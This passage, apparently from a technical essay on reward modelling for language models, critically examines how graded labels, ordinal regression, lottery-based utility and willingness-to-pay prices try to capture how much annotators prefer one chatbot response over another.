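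If the group isn't split, the choice rate does contain information about strength. Under Sun and colleagues' third assumption, the gap in scores is the average difference between annotators' evaluations of the two responses, divided by the spread of those differences across annotators. But people disagree more about some subjects than others. An average difference of 2 produces a choice rate of 88 per cent if the logistic spread is 1, as it might be for arithmetic, but only 62 per cent if the spread is 4, as it might be for political humour. A model with the spread fixed at 1 would record the second difference as 0.5 instead of 2. Whitfill and Slocum report that the prices annotators put on improvements do not follow a logistic distribution, but they pooled prices from many pairs, and the assumption is about the spread within a single pair.

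*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score for each response with a probability for every rating on a scale. If annotators split into two opposed groups, the distribution can show two peaks. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this because it in effect gives every response a distribution of the same fixed shape. On standard tests, the method chose the preferred response 2.9 to 7.4 per cent more accurately than earlier reward models, but those tests do not check estimates of how much better one response is than another. A choice rate of 50 per cent could also come from either two opposed groups or one undecided group.

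Developers could distinguish those cases by asking the same annotators again after they have forgotten their answers. Suppose a response wins 75 per cent of the time. If annotators have firm but different opinions, nearly all will repeat their choice. If each annotator is undecided and picks the response with 75 per cent probability, only 62.5 per cent will choose the same way twice. A single round of comparisons gives the same score gap in both cases.

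## Graded labels and rating scales

Developers can also ask annotators how much better one response is than the other, using grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". These grades could distinguish the spelling mistake from the dangerous dose, because annotators who nearly all choose the better response in both cases can still grade the two preferences differently. But the grades have only an order, and training requires numbers, so developers have to choose how far apart the grades are or estimate the distances with a statistical procedure.

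### Numbers chosen by hand

*Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three methods in which developers chose the numbers themselves. Meta used margins for its Llama 2 models in 2023. In 2024, Wang and colleagues used loss weights with HelpSteer2, a public dataset of graded comparisons. Gunter and colleagues used soft labels for Apple's language models the same year. In the formulas below, $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from Bradley-Terry training.

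| Method | Numbers, from the strongest grade to the weakest | Training loss for one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Margins (Llama 2) | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ |
| Loss weights (HelpSteer2) | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ |
| Soft labels (Gunter and colleagues) | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ |

With margins, a "significantly better" pair has the same loss at a gap of 4 as a "negligibly better" pair has at a gap of 1. The method assumes that neighbouring grades are equally spaced, one unit of log odds apart. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators choose the same response. If all 100 grade their preference as negligible, the loss is lowest at the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap of 1.10. If all 100 grade it as significant, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.70, even though the annotators are still split 75 to 25.

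Loss weights, by contrast, matter only when comparisons with different grades favor different responses. If every comparison has the same grade, multiplying all the losses by 3 doesn't change the reward gap that minimizes the loss. Suppose 80 annotators call the first response slightly better and 20 call the second significantly better. Without weights, the first leads by $\log(80/20) = 1.39$. Weights of 1 and 3 shrink its lead to $\log(80/60) = 0.29$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adapts another team's rule, in which the weights rise from 1 for the weakest grade to 3 and then to 10 for the strongest. With weights of 1 and 10, the second response wins by 0.92. The annotators' labels are the same each time, so the winner depends on whether a strong preference counts as three slight ones or ten. That number could be a fact about the annotators only if their preferences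 had a ratio scale.

A soft label treats the grade as a probability, which sets a target for the gap. For a "better" label of 0.85, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ and rises again beyond it. The four probabilities are evenly spaced, but the gaps they imply are 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so the step between the top two grades is about two and a half times the step between the bottom two. Margins and soft labels therefore imply different distances between the same grades, even though both look like the neutral choice of equal steps.

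Developers can avoid having to set distances between grades by discarding the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four grades for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and dropped every comparison with a weaker grade. This wastes the work of annotators who graded the close comparisons.

### Learning the distances

*Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes to estimate the distances with ordinal regression, a method that statisticians developed for ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe. In HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, the grades run from −3 to 3, with 0 for two responses that are about equal. The method places the reward gap on a line and cuts the line into seven bands with six thresholds, $\zeta$. The annotator sees the gap with some random error and reports the band it seems to fall in.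 If the error is logistic, the chance of a grade is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - \Delta)$$

where the two thresholds are the edges of that grade's band. Suppose the thresholds lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on either side of zero, and the first response scores 2 points higher than the second. The annotator will then give grade 2 about 35 per cent of the time, grade 3 about 27 per cent and grade 1 about 20 per cent. In the remaining 18 per cent, they will call the responses equal or prefer the other one.

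Training fits the network and the thresholds together to maximize the probability of the recorded grades. The bands can have different widths, so the steps between grades need not be equal. In the symmetric version, the thresholds below zero mirror those above it, which is reasonable because the order of the two responses is usually arbitrary. A variant adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of, without modelling probabilities.

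This is better than choosing 3, 2 and 1 by intuition, but the widths depend on the assumption that errors follow a logistic curve with the same spread for every comparison, as well as on the labels. Thurstone's and Xing's examples gave reasons to doubt that assumption. The same thresholds also have to apply to all the annotators, even if they use the same grade for different amounts of improvement.

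### A unit that the labels do not fix

*Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that the learned scores have another weakness. If every gap in the training data already falls in the correct band, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. For example, if a gap is 1.5 and the correct band runs from 1 to 2, the model gives the correct grade a probability of $\sigma(0.5) - \sigma(-0.5)$, or 24 per cent. Multiplying everything by 10 makes the gap 15 and the band 10 to 20, which raises the probability to 99 per cent. A larger multiplier always lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum.

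The proof works only if every label fits, because the loss on a label in the wrong band rises roughly in proportion to the multiplier and would eventually stop the growth. In an experiment on HelpSteer3, however, the thresholds kept growing throughout training without regularisation. They settled when a regulariser added $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 or 1. Rewards were slightly smaller when $\lambda$ was 1. So the unit of these rewards depends at least partly on the developer's choice of $\lambda$.

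An arbitrary unit is harmless on an interval scale, but the regulariser may also change the ratios between gaps. It squares the thresholds, so a threshold at 3 adds nine times as much to the penalty as one at 1. This tends to pull the strongest grades inwards during training.

The arbitrary unit undermines one of the paper's most striking results. When a reward model scores the worse response higher, the size of its error is the difference between the two scores. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the average error was 3.83 for a plain Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for the ordinal one, which is 87 per cent lower. But these figures are in different units, because the regulariser kept the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry scores by 8 would reduce its average error to 0.48 without changing any ranking. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282,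 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on units.

### How well the learned grades predict

The main experiments covered three language models, each trained on each of the two datasets and tested on two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in all. The symmetric ordinal method scored highest in seven. Its average score across the twelve was 71.1 per cent, against 69.4 for loss weights, 69.1 for margins and 66.8 for soft labels. Both benchmarks check only which response a model scores higher, so they measure only how well it orders responses.

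In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the models could predict the grades on 448 HelpSteer2 comparisons kept out of training. The rival methods have no thresholds, so the researchers fitted some to each finished model.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Margins, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
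| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Loss weights, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |

The ordinal method clearly did best, though the methods it was compared with were weak. Two of them predicted the exact grade less often than the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing at random among the seven grades. The ordinal model's predictions were wrong by an average of 1.06 grades, slightly more than the difference between "slightly better" and "better".

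*Beyond Binary Preferences* also gives much higher figures, about 55 per cent exact and 85 per cent within one grade, for the validation part of HelpSteer3, a different dataset. The researchers used validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, so the test figures of 29.7 and 72.5 per cent are the safer guide to how well the method predicts the grades of new comparisons. On the HelpSteer2 comparisons it had trained on, the same model reached 60.2 and 95.7 per cent.

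### Moving every label by one grade

In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels before training. Moving every label by one grade gave a RewardBench average of 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. The similar scores could suggest either that the method is very robust or that the grades carry no useful information about strength.

The details of the corruption support neither conclusion. The simulation moved each label up or down at random with equal probability, so the errors largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. The paper nevertheless describes the shifts as systematic, like those of an annotator who always overstates a preference, and suggests that the thresholds absorb the bias, but there was no consistent bias to absorb. A shift of one grade also never reverses a preference; at worst, it turns "slightly better" into a tie. The corrupted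 labels therefore still mostly recorded which response was better and roughly whether the preference was strong.

The experiment shows that training tolerates random mistakes of one grade. Replacing labels with random grades did far more damage, lowering the average to 75.7 per cent when half the labels were random and to 53.2 per cent, close to guessing, when all of them were. The experiment didn't test what happens when one annotator consistently grades a step higher than another, which is the more likely problem with real labels.

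The experiment also roughly shows how much scores vary by chance. Moving 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the labels produced average scores of 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6, with no steady decline. The paper treats these differences as meaningless, yet they are as large as many of the differences between methods in the main experiments, which used a single random seed.

### Grades as forecasts of agreement

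Liu and colleagues give each grade a numerical meaning before annotation starts. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population would prefer that response. A label of 1 then stands for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The only assumption is that the average label for a pair equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. If that share is 80 per cent and annotators can say only "better", "same" or "worse", the assumption holds when 60 per cent say "better" and 40 per cent say "same", because $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Training then uses the same loss as for soft labels.

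Given this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades never make the learning problem noisier, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which describes how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Intuitively, an annotator who thinks two responses are equal but has to pick one will choose at random, which adds noise to the data.

Defining grades by expected agreement lets people check them, which the other methods don't allow. If annotators grade a response as slightly better and 95 per cent of a large sample then choose it, the grade was wrong. But the grades then measure how many people are expected to prefer a response, rather than how much better it is. A response that is better only because it avoids an obvious spelling mistake must get the top grade, since almost everyone would choose it. The method also has every problem of inferring strength of preference from choice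 rates.

The numbers also vary within the project. The lay summary published with *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* at a 2025 conference equates "slightly better" with 60 per cent, while the experiments with five grades use 80. The corresponding reward gaps are 0.41 for 60 per cent, 1.10 for 75 and 1.39 for 80. The developer can choose any of these percentages if annotators follow a stated guideline, but if they use the phrase in its everyday sense, only a survey could show which is closest.

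Liu and colleagues took a strong existing reward model as the truth and drew labels from it in a way that satisfied their assumption, rather than using human grades. A small Llama model trained on plain choices scored 76.7 per cent on RewardBench, against 80.2 with three grades, 81.0 with five and 81.9 with the exact probabilities. This is good evidence that grades would help if annotators were unbiased on average. They support that condition by citing Francis Galton's report that 787 people's guesses at the weight of an ox averaged within a pound of the truth, although Galton could check the guesses against the ox's actual weight.

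### Rating responses one at a time

An annotator can also rate each response separately, so that answers to different prompts can be compared. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model to spread its probability over ratings from 1 to 9. The training objective is the chance that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other. Renumbering the ratings without changing their order leaves this chance unchanged, so the objective is purely ordinal.

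The final reward is not a measured magnitude, because the method averages the ratings as if they were equally spaced. A different spacing could reverse which of two responses gets the higher reward, as it did with the steady and erratic models, and the training objective gives no reason to prefer one spacing over another. Using the single most likely rating instead requires no spacing, but it lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5 per cent, mainly because so many responses tied.

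They also trained a version with uneven quality levels. Normally "bad" covers ratings 1 to 3, "normal" 4 to 6 and "good" 7 to 9. The variant used 0 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 9. The overall score hardly changed, at 73.8 against 73.9. This shows that the boundaries make little difference to picking the better response, but not that the ratings are evenly spaced.

Subtracting one rating from another to get a preference strength also assumes that people who rate responses separately would reach the same verdict if they compared them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and in a separate task chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers turned each pair of ratings into a verdict, treating equal ratings as a tie, and counted how often it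 matched the direct comparison.

| Result for a pair | Human annotators (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from ratings and comparison | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* reports that the two methods disagree 60 per cent of the time. Most of these disagreements involve a tie, so the figure, though accurate under the paper's definition, sounds worse than it is. An annotator who gives both responses a 5 may still have a preference too slight for a seven-point scale to record. Opposite winners are more serious, and they occurred in about a third of the human-annotated pairs where both methods produced a winner.

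Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scored the same way, the human ratings and rankings agree 63.1 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the first figure involves a majority vote, but it suggests that switching from ratings to rankings may cause little more disagreement than switching annotators.

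There is some evidence that the method matters too. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the dense response down for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses directly with another model's answers, the rankings-based model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-based one by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the rankings-based model and 5.0 for the ratings-based one. Those two gains are too close to tell apart with 553 test prompts, but the large advantage of training on rankings had disappeared.

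### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have had a similar argument about surveys of happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examined answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers often analyse these with a threshold model much like the one for graded preferences. They assume that happiness follows a normal curve within each group and that two thresholds divide it into the three answers. Here are two invented groups, with thresholds at 0 and 1:

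| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average on the normal scale | Average after exponentiating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% | 0.5 | 1.87 |
| Second | 34.5% | 38.1% | 27.4% | 0.4 | 2.46 |

Happiness has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. Replacing every value $h$ with $e^h$ keeps everyone in the same order and leaves every survey answer unchanged, but the second group now has the higher average. Fitting a statistical model therefore did not remove the problem of reversed averages, because the comparison now depends on the assumption of a normal curve instead of on the hand-assigned codes 1, 2 and 3.

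Bond and Lang show that the ranking of two groups is certain to survive this transformation only when their spreads are exactly equal. They reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible. They also tested the assumption that different groups use the answer options in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

For reward labels, the two groups could be the graded answers of two chatbots, or of one chatbot before and after training. The same objection applies to the threshold model in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, because the distances it learns depend on the logistic curve. A comparison is safer if, for every grade, one chatbot has at least as large a share of answers at or above that grade as the other, because no order-preserving set of numerical codes can then give it the lower average. Even this comparison does not meet Bond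 and Lang's standard, because two answers with the same grade can differ in quality.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022) defend numerical ratings in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, using surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. A single satisfaction rating predicted people's later actions better than a combined set of economic and social variables. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to go to hospital. The relationship was also fairly close to linear, so each step on the scale went with a roughly equal change in the chance of leaving.

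The two papers are compatible, because a number can predict behaviour well even when the ranking of two groups' averages depends on an untested assumption. The straight line gives some support for treating the steps between levels as equal, but only relative to a chosen outcome. Suppose the share of people who quit their jobs is 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent at four neighbouring levels of satisfaction. The steps are equal in percentage points, but in log odds they are 0.35, 0.46 and 0.75.

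Developers could run the same kind of study on graded labels. They might record how often users correct a chatbot's answers, and check whether choosing a "significantly better" answer over its rival prevents three times as many corrections as choosing a "slightly better" one. If it did, there would be some basis for weights of 3 and 1, but not 10 and 1, when the goal is to reduce corrections. The right ratio might be quite different for preventing injuries from bad medical advice.

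## Strength measured in money and risk

People also show how much an improvement matters to them by what they would risk or pay to get it. A measure built on these trade-offs doesn't require people to report their feelings or a developer to choose the spacing between grades. It relies only on choices. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto considered choices the only secure basis for claims about utility, or how good an outcome is for someone. Choices between gambles can reveal how large the differences in utility are, while a choice between tea and coffee reveals only which one a person prefers.

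### Scoring an answer by its odds

An annotator has read three answers to a prompt: the worst, the best and a mediocre one. A developer offers her either the mediocre answer for certain or a lottery that gives the best answer with probability $p$ and the worst one otherwise. At 99 per cent she takes the lottery, and at 5 per cent she takes the mediocre answer. Somewhere in between she stops caring which she gets. If that happens at 70 per cent, and the worst answer scores 0 and the best 1, the mediocre answer scores

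$$u = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

The step from worst to mediocre is then 2.3 times the step from mediocre to best. If the two ends were set at 10 and 30 instead, the mediocre answer would be at 24 and the ratio would stay the same.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what someone's choices must be like for such scores to exist. The usual modern version has four axioms:

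1. Completeness: the annotator can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if she likes $a$ at least as much as $b$, and $b$ at least as much as $c$, she likes $a$ at least as much as $c$.
3. Continuity: if she prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, some lottery between $a$ and $c$ is exactly as good to her as $b$.
4. Independence: if she prefers $a$ to $b$, she still prefers $a$ when both come with the same added chance of getting $z$ instead.

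If her choices satisfy all four conditions, we can give each answer a score so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average score. These scores form an interval scale.

People don't always satisfy the axioms. Continuity rules out an answer so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking, but some annotators may feel that way about an answer that gives a fatal dose. The French economist Maurice Allais found a case where many people violate independence. They prefer a certain \$1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of \$1 million, a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million to an 11 per cent chance of \$1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so no set of scores fits both preferences.

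A developer can run a similar check on chatbot responses. On a scale where the worst answer scores 0, a mediocre one 0.7 and the best 1, a decent answer scores 0.85 if the annotator values it exactly as much as a coin toss between the mediocre answer and the best. She should then also be willing to trade the decent answer for an 85 per cent chance of the best and a 15 per cent chance of the worst. If she insists on a 95 per cent chance of the best, the scale has failed the check.

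Lotteries are a natural fit for the problem of the steady and erratic models. Someone who sends one prompt at random gets a good answer for certain from the steady model, and an even chance of a poor or an excellent one from the erratic model. Whitfill and Slocum generalize this by treating a language model as a collection of lotteries over responses, one for each prompt. They show that preferences between models obey the four axioms exactly when there is some reward $r$ for which the preferred model always has the higher total

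$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The rewards must share one unit across all prompts, but rankings within each prompt do not supply that unit. The theorem about the limits of ordinal data is based on this fact.

### What the 0.7 measures

In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that lottery scores are not what earlier economists had meant by utility. Jevons and Marshall used the word to analyse choices without risk, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe choices between gambles. A score derived from gambles need not equal the intensity of a preference. The annotator might hold out for a 70 per cent chance of the best answer because the mediocre one is nearly as good, or because she dislikes gambling.

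If asked directly, she might say the mediocre answer is exactly halfway between the other two. Her scale of preference strength would then be 0, 0.5, 1, and her scale for gambles 0, 0.7, 1. (The second is roughly the square root of the first.) Each scale could satisfy its own axioms, and both rank the answers in the same order. They differ only in the size of the gaps between answers, which the developer wanted to know.

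Philosophers and economists have argued about the same distinction in ethics. John Harsanyi proved, from assumptions that include the lottery axioms, that overall good is a sum of individuals' lottery utilities, and he took this to support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that lottery utility may not measure well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the meaning of "well-being" before decision theory was compatible with several ways of turning a ranking into quantities, so Harsanyi was entitled to pick one.

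The reply works for preference strength too, but it helps a developer less than it helps Harsanyi. If "how much better" has several legitimate meanings, the developer may choose the one based on gambles, but can't then use the result as evidence about the others. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, takes Ellsberg's side further. He describes lottery utility as a mix of a person's welfare and their attitude to risk in that welfare, and proposes a measure that separates the two while still using only ordinal evidence.

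Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two scales to be the same up to a positive affine transformation. The definitions imply a simple check. If the scales match, then whenever an annotator judges one answer to be halfway between two others in strength, she should also be indifferent between that answer and a coin toss between the other two.

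Experiments on money give this some support. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, derived one set of utilities from people's choices under risk and another from their introspective judgements of preference strength. The two agreed well once the researchers analysed the risky choices with prospect theory, which allows for people treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. If our annotator treats a 70 per cent chance as though it were 53 per cent, for example, her mediocre answer belongs at 0.53, very close to the halfway point she gave when asked directly. These experiments don't show whether the agreement extends to medical advice.

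I think the reason for her 70 per cent matters more for training than the number does. Repeated over a million prompts, the lottery she was offered would produce about 700,000 best answers and 300,000 worst ones.

If she insisted on 70 per cent because a single gamble makes her nervous, that reason largely disappears at this scale, but if she did so because the worst answer is dreadful, her reason still fully applies. A developer could tell these reasons apart by asking her about proportions of answers instead of the chance of getting one.

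Stating the odds also avoids a difficulty that Ellsberg later raised about cases where the probabilities themselves are unclear. Moscati and Zappia recount in *Between Worlds* how he devised gambles in which reasonable people deliberately violated the leading theory of the time. Developers often face such cases because they rarely know exactly which prompts users will send.

### Asking for a price

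Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery questions to future work and use money. Their annotators put the better response on top and type in their willingness to pay, the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the worse one. If the price were any higher, they would rather keep the money. The reward model then learns to make the gap between its scores match the stated amount $w_i$, by minimising the squared error:

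$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

Here $y_i'$ is the better response and $y_i$ the worse one. When several people price the same pair, the best-fitting gap is their average payment. If 75 of 100 annotators would pay \$1 for the first response and 25 would pay \$5 for the second, the second scores \$0.50 higher, whereas Bradley-Terry training scores the first 1.10 higher. If everyone would pay ten cents to remove a typo, the gap is ten cents, whereas Bradley-Terry training would push it towards infinity because the choice is unanimous.

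Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data to cover every pair of responses, maximising this reward always selects the most preferred model. They assume that each stated payment equals the true difference in value, so the proof can't show that the payments are accurate. They also adapt DPO to the same loss and call the result CDPO.

Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The five annotators were a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers who earned about \$15 an hour. They reported that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than making a plain choice.

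Some annotators gave prices, while others assigned one reference improvement a value of 1 and rated the rest relative to it. The second approach is Stevens's method of magnitude estimation, applied to chatbot answers instead of tones. The dataset combines both kinds of number to increase its size.

One published example has a value of 6.34 and another has a value of 0.13. In the first, the losing answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In the second, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the winner was more formal and informative. It is sensible to rank the first improvement above the second. Taken literally, the values also imply that the first is worth about 49 times as much, but the sensible ranking is not evidence for that ratio.

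Whitfill and Slocum also compared how well models trained by CDPO and DPO predicted unseen prices. CDPO's squared error was 56 per cent lower. The prices therefore contain information that DPO doesn't extract from plain choices. But CDPO trains on prices from the same five people, so it could also learn their habits in using numbers.

### Three experiments

The first experiment gives the best evidence that the amounts measure something. Whitfill and Slocum took two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge the models as a whole. Annotators chose and priced the better response on each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method was used to find the best mixture of the two models, and it succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred overall.

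In this setting, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, and CDPO favours the one with the larger total payment. If an annotator would pay \$5 for the first model's answer on one prompt, and \$1 and \$2 for the second model's answers on the other two, DPO picks the second model and CDPO picks the first.

| Cases | CDPO picked the preferred model | DPO picked the preferred model |
|---|---|---|
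| All 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| The 48 where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100 because a model counted as correct if the annotator liked it at least as much as the other model. The figures imply about 12 ties, leaving 32 cases where only CDPO was correct and 4 where only DPO was. Adding up the payments therefore predicted a separate, purely ordinal judgement better than counting wins did, as expected if the payments are cardinal. The test is modest because it checks only which total is larger, and because annotators who had just typed in three prices may have added them up themselves.

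The result may also be somewhat exaggerated. Whitfill and Slocum disclose in the paper's appendix that they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results. Selecting a design this way tends to inflate the measured effect, especially if the 401 cases include the pilot cases.

The second experiment used a reward model's scores, instead of people's judgments, as the ground truth. The reward model scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. CDPO used the exact gap between the two scores, while DPO used only their order. Both methods trained the same language model, Mistral-7B, and the reward model then scored the trained models' responses. CDPO's improvement over the starting model was 50 per cent larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with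 large gaps.

The "true" scores came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which Whitfill and Slocum had trained further on CardinalPrefs. They don't describe its original training, but reward models of this type usually learn from pairwise comparisons. If this one did, the gaps between its scores began as log odds of choice, which Whitfill and Slocum reject as a measure of importance. A single pass over the prices in CardinalPrefs may have changed those gaps only partly. In that case, the experiment would still show that a method given the gaps raises an average score more than one given only the order, but not that the gaps measure how much people care.

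They conclude that cardinal data would be better even if developers could collect only a tenth as much of it. The simulation can't support that conclusion because its labels, unlike real prices, contained no errors. When several annotators judged the same small set of pairs, their labels agreed only about 67 per cent of the time.

The third experiment repeated the training with the real prices.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
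|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, CDPO gave up some accuracy on style to gain some on substance, but the evidence is weak. Both methods were barely better than chance at ranking the preferred response higher. The row weighted by willingness to pay uses the quantity that CDPO trains on, so Claude's ratings are the fairer test, and they show a gain of 3 points. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55 per cent more often, but on a test of 500 prompts, the size of the original version, that is about ten more wins, which chance could easily produce.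 The paper gives no margins of error for this experiment and wrongly claims that benchmark scores are "not amenable to statistical significance testing".

Changing $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, had a larger effect than changing the method. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked the preferred response higher 65 per cent of the time and DPO 50 per cent. At 0.25, both did so 34 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum present these results as a sign of robustness because CDPO never scored below DPO, but the result at 0.25 needs to be explained first. No independent team appears to have published a replication as of October 2026.

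### Objections to stated prices

Although \$5 is always five times \$1, it is worth five times as much to an annotator only if her value for money is linear. Whitfill and Slocum assume this throughout, which is reasonable for small sums. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to one's wealth. Even on his theory, someone with \$10,000 loses only 5.001 times as much value by paying \$5 as by paying \$1. The assumption breaks down for an answer that could kill someone, because nobody can pay more than they have to avoid it.

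Differences between people are harder to handle. On Bernoulli's theory, a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with \$10,000 as to someone with \$100,000, so equal prices can express very different strengths of preference. Whitfill and Slocum respond by dividing each annotator's prices by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this with their result that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing, but that result applies to one person's values multiplied by one constant. Using a different constant for each of five people changes how much each person's values count in the pooled data.

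If one annotator names prices of \$10 and \$2 and another names \$1 and 20 cents, dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation makes the two sets identical. That is right if the second annotator is just poorer or thriftier, but wrong if they care less about chatbots or happened to receive pairs with smaller differences. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the combined prices form a smooth distribution with a single peak. But the division gives every annotator the same spread, so the distribution would probably look much the same whether or not the adjustment was right.

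Nobody in the study paid for a better answer. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be ideal, and cite a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. That review of 28 studies found that the median hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the real one, with some ratios far higher. Schmidt and Bijmolt's 2020 review, on consumer goods, put the average overstatement at 21 per cent. A constant overstatement would not matter here, because multiplying every price by 1.35 leaves the ratios between gaps unchanged. But the ratios would be distorted if people exaggerated more for some improvements than for others, which they might do if paying to fix a medical error sounds more responsible than paying for a better joke.

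Economists have also found that the prices people state can vary little with the amount of a good on offer. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were \$80, \$78 and \$88. Defenders of such surveys reply that better-designed ones usually do find higher prices for larger goods. But higher prices are not enough for a reward, because its gaps have to grow in proportion to the improvement. If an annotator would pay \$2 to correct one serious error and \$3 to correct five equally serious ones, training on her prices will undervalue correcting all five. Comparing the price of going from a bad answer to a good one with the prices of the two steps in between would reveal the problem and also test the axiom on adjacent gaps.

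Prices and choices can even rank the same options differently. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that many people choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, yet put a higher price on the gamble with the large prize. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on decades of such research to argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the question, particularly when the judgement concerns values. They think developers should check whether annotations measure genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. The prices annotators enter when comparing two chatbot answers are an obvious candidate for that check, since hardly anyone has bought a single answer before or has a going rate in mind.

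The priorities people state in general terms can also differ from what they reward in particular cases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined this using PRISM, a dataset that links people's stated priorities to their ratings of chatbot responses. Those priorities matched the qualities people perceived in responses overall, but on average had almost no relation to the measurable text features meant to represent those qualities. Requests about length were more informative, and did track how much weight people gave to length. The prices in CardinalPrefs concern particular pairs of responses, so they are closer to these requests than to a general statement that accuracy matters.

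## When a ranking is enough and when it is not

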